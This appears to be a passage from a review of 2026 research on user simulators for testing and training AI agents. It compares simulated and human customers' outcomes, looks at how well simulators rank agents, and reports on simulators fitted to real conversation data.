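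The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To choose the tasks, they ran each candidate five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then selected three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. The agent's average success rate on the selected tasks was therefore 50% with the simulated customer, compared with 45.2% with people in the United States.

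Although these averages are similar, the success rates with the simulator were too low on some tasks and too high on others. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator.

Some of the error on the hardest tasks may be due to chance. A task with a true success rate of 30% will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, and would then count as one of the hardest. It would probably look easier in a second test, even with the same simulator. Chance is less likely to explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, because most of the shop's tasks were easier than that and repeat tests would tend to raise the score.

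The simulator also matched some groups of people better than others. The table compares groups of participants aged 18 to 34, listed from best matched to worst. The middle column is the average difference between the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator, measured separately at each level of difficulty.

| Participants | Average difference, in points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
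| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The agent's success rate did not differ significantly between countries, but it did between speakers of two American dialects. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The difference between dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. However, the speakers of Standard American English were all White and the others were all Black, so the study cannot show that dialect itself was the cause.

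Simulated and human customers also exposed different problems. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers. They judged that the agent alone was at fault in 49% of the simulated conversations and 24% of the human ones. Failures with people more often began with the customer misunderstanding or leaving something out. A developer who relied on simulated tests might therefore improve how accurately the agent carries out requests but overlook how well it handles unclear ones.

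### Whether simulators rank agents as people do

Neither study can show whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each tested only one agent with human participants. A simulator could get the ranking wrong if it helped some agents more than others. For example, an agent that rarely asks questions might benefit most from a simulated customer who volunteers all the relevant information.

Two other studies from 2026 do compare several systems. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots based on Meta's Llama. The researchers left one unmodified, gave another a description of the user, trained a third on many people's preferences, and trained a fourth on the same preferences with an adjustment for each user. GPT-4o then played a simulated twin of each participant, based on that person's profile, and talked to the same four chatbots.

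People and their twins ranked the four chatbots in the same overall order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But a twin picked its human counterpart's favourite in only 32.3% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. When people both rated and ranked the same conversations, the two methods gave the same favourite 68.8% of the time. The twins could get the overall order right because many of their individual errors cancelled out over 1,855 trials.

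This worked partly because Kirk and colleagues randomised the order in which the twins saw the chatbots. The twins chose the first chatbot as best 44.9% of the time and the last only 7.2%, while people showed only a slight preference for the last position. A test that always showed the same chatbot first could easily have produced the wrong winner.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, studied agents that create things such as web apps, games and designs. They had six simulators re-enact 351 real sessions and ranked nine agents by the simulators' reactions. A language model labelled each reaction. Accepting the work or ending the session raised an agent's score, while corrections and rejections lowered it. The human ranking came from users' reactions in about 1,000 other real sessions per agent.

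The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Nine agents make 36 pairs. The best simulator had a tau of 0.67, so it put about 30 pairs in the same order as people did and six in the opposite order. A random ranking would match people's order on 18 pairs on average.

The table shows each simulator's ranking score, which also accounts for the gaps between agents, and two measures of how closely the simulator resembled people. Three of the simulators received a detailed profile of the user from the original session. τ²-bench is the successor to τ-bench.

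| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Similarity to people as a group | Similarity to the individual user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena, using GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile-based, using Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Profile-based, using GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile-based, using Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench, using GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

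The simulator that behaved most like people as a group was not the best at ranking agents. Across the six simulators, the rank correlation between similarity to people as a group and performance at ranking agents was −0.06. Similarity to the individual user predicted ranking performance somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.49, but six simulators are too few to establish either pattern.

One example suggests how a simulator can misjudge agents. A user asked for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the image files, while another provided only prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". Such undeserved praise raises the worse agent's score.

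The true agreement with people could also be lower than 0.67, because the same language model labelled both the human and the simulated reactions. If it tended to mislabel reactions to a particular agent, the same errors could appear in both sets and make the rankings look more alike than they are.

### Simulators fitted to human data

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, trained a system on about 170,000 conversations to turn a person's style and behaviour into written instructions for a simulator. They tested it on 483 of the human conversations from the Sim2Real study, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time.

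The results depended on the model that followed the instructions. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the difference between simulated and human success rates fell from 21 points to 12. With GPT-5.4 mini it stayed at 9 points, and with Llama 3.1 8B it grew from 21 to 35. Another method made the Gemini simulator seem more natural by one measure, but the difference in success rates was 34 points. Kantharuban and Mueller did not test whether their simulators would rank several agents correctly.

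Fitting a simulator to human data may also bring its ratings closer to those people give. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used 909 conversations in which people had rated an assistant that helped them with maths or writing. Ratings from its trained simulators correlated better with the human ratings than those from simulators that were only prompted.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used simulators to train assistants and then tested the assistants with people. One simulator was a language model told to act like a user. The other was the same model after further training on user messages from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers trained a copy of a small assistant with each simulator, keeping everything else the same.

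In the human test, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn. The table compares their choices with the scores, from 0 to 100, that language models gave the assistants in simulated conversations.

| Assistant | With the role-playing simulator | With the fitted simulator | With a second fitted simulator | Preferred by people to the original |
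|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 | |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fitted simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

In tests with the role-playing simulator, the two trained assistants looked equally good and far better than the original. But people saw no clear difference between the original and the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator. They preferred the assistant trained with the fitted simulator to both, choosing it over the other trained assistant 57.3% of the time.

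Testing an assistant with the simulator that trained it has much the same weakness as self-play, because the assistant may have learned to suit that partner. This could also have favoured the assistant trained with the first fitted simulator, but the second, which was fitted to separate conversations and not used in training, gave almost the same results. With both fitted simulators, the assistant that people preferred clearly came first, but the other trained assistant also gained about 12 points, an improvement that people did not notice.

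Suh and colleagues also tested additional assistants trained with simulators of different sizes. Language models judged the assistants' responses to a benchmark of real user requests. Assistants trained with a larger fitted simulator did better, but enlarging the role-playing simulator made no significant difference.

However, human data from one kind of conversation may not prepare a simulator for another. UserLM-8B, which was also trained on WildChat, had an index of only 62.0 in the Sim2Real study. When playing the customer, it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. It is also a small model, so the mismatch in data may not be the only reason for its low index.
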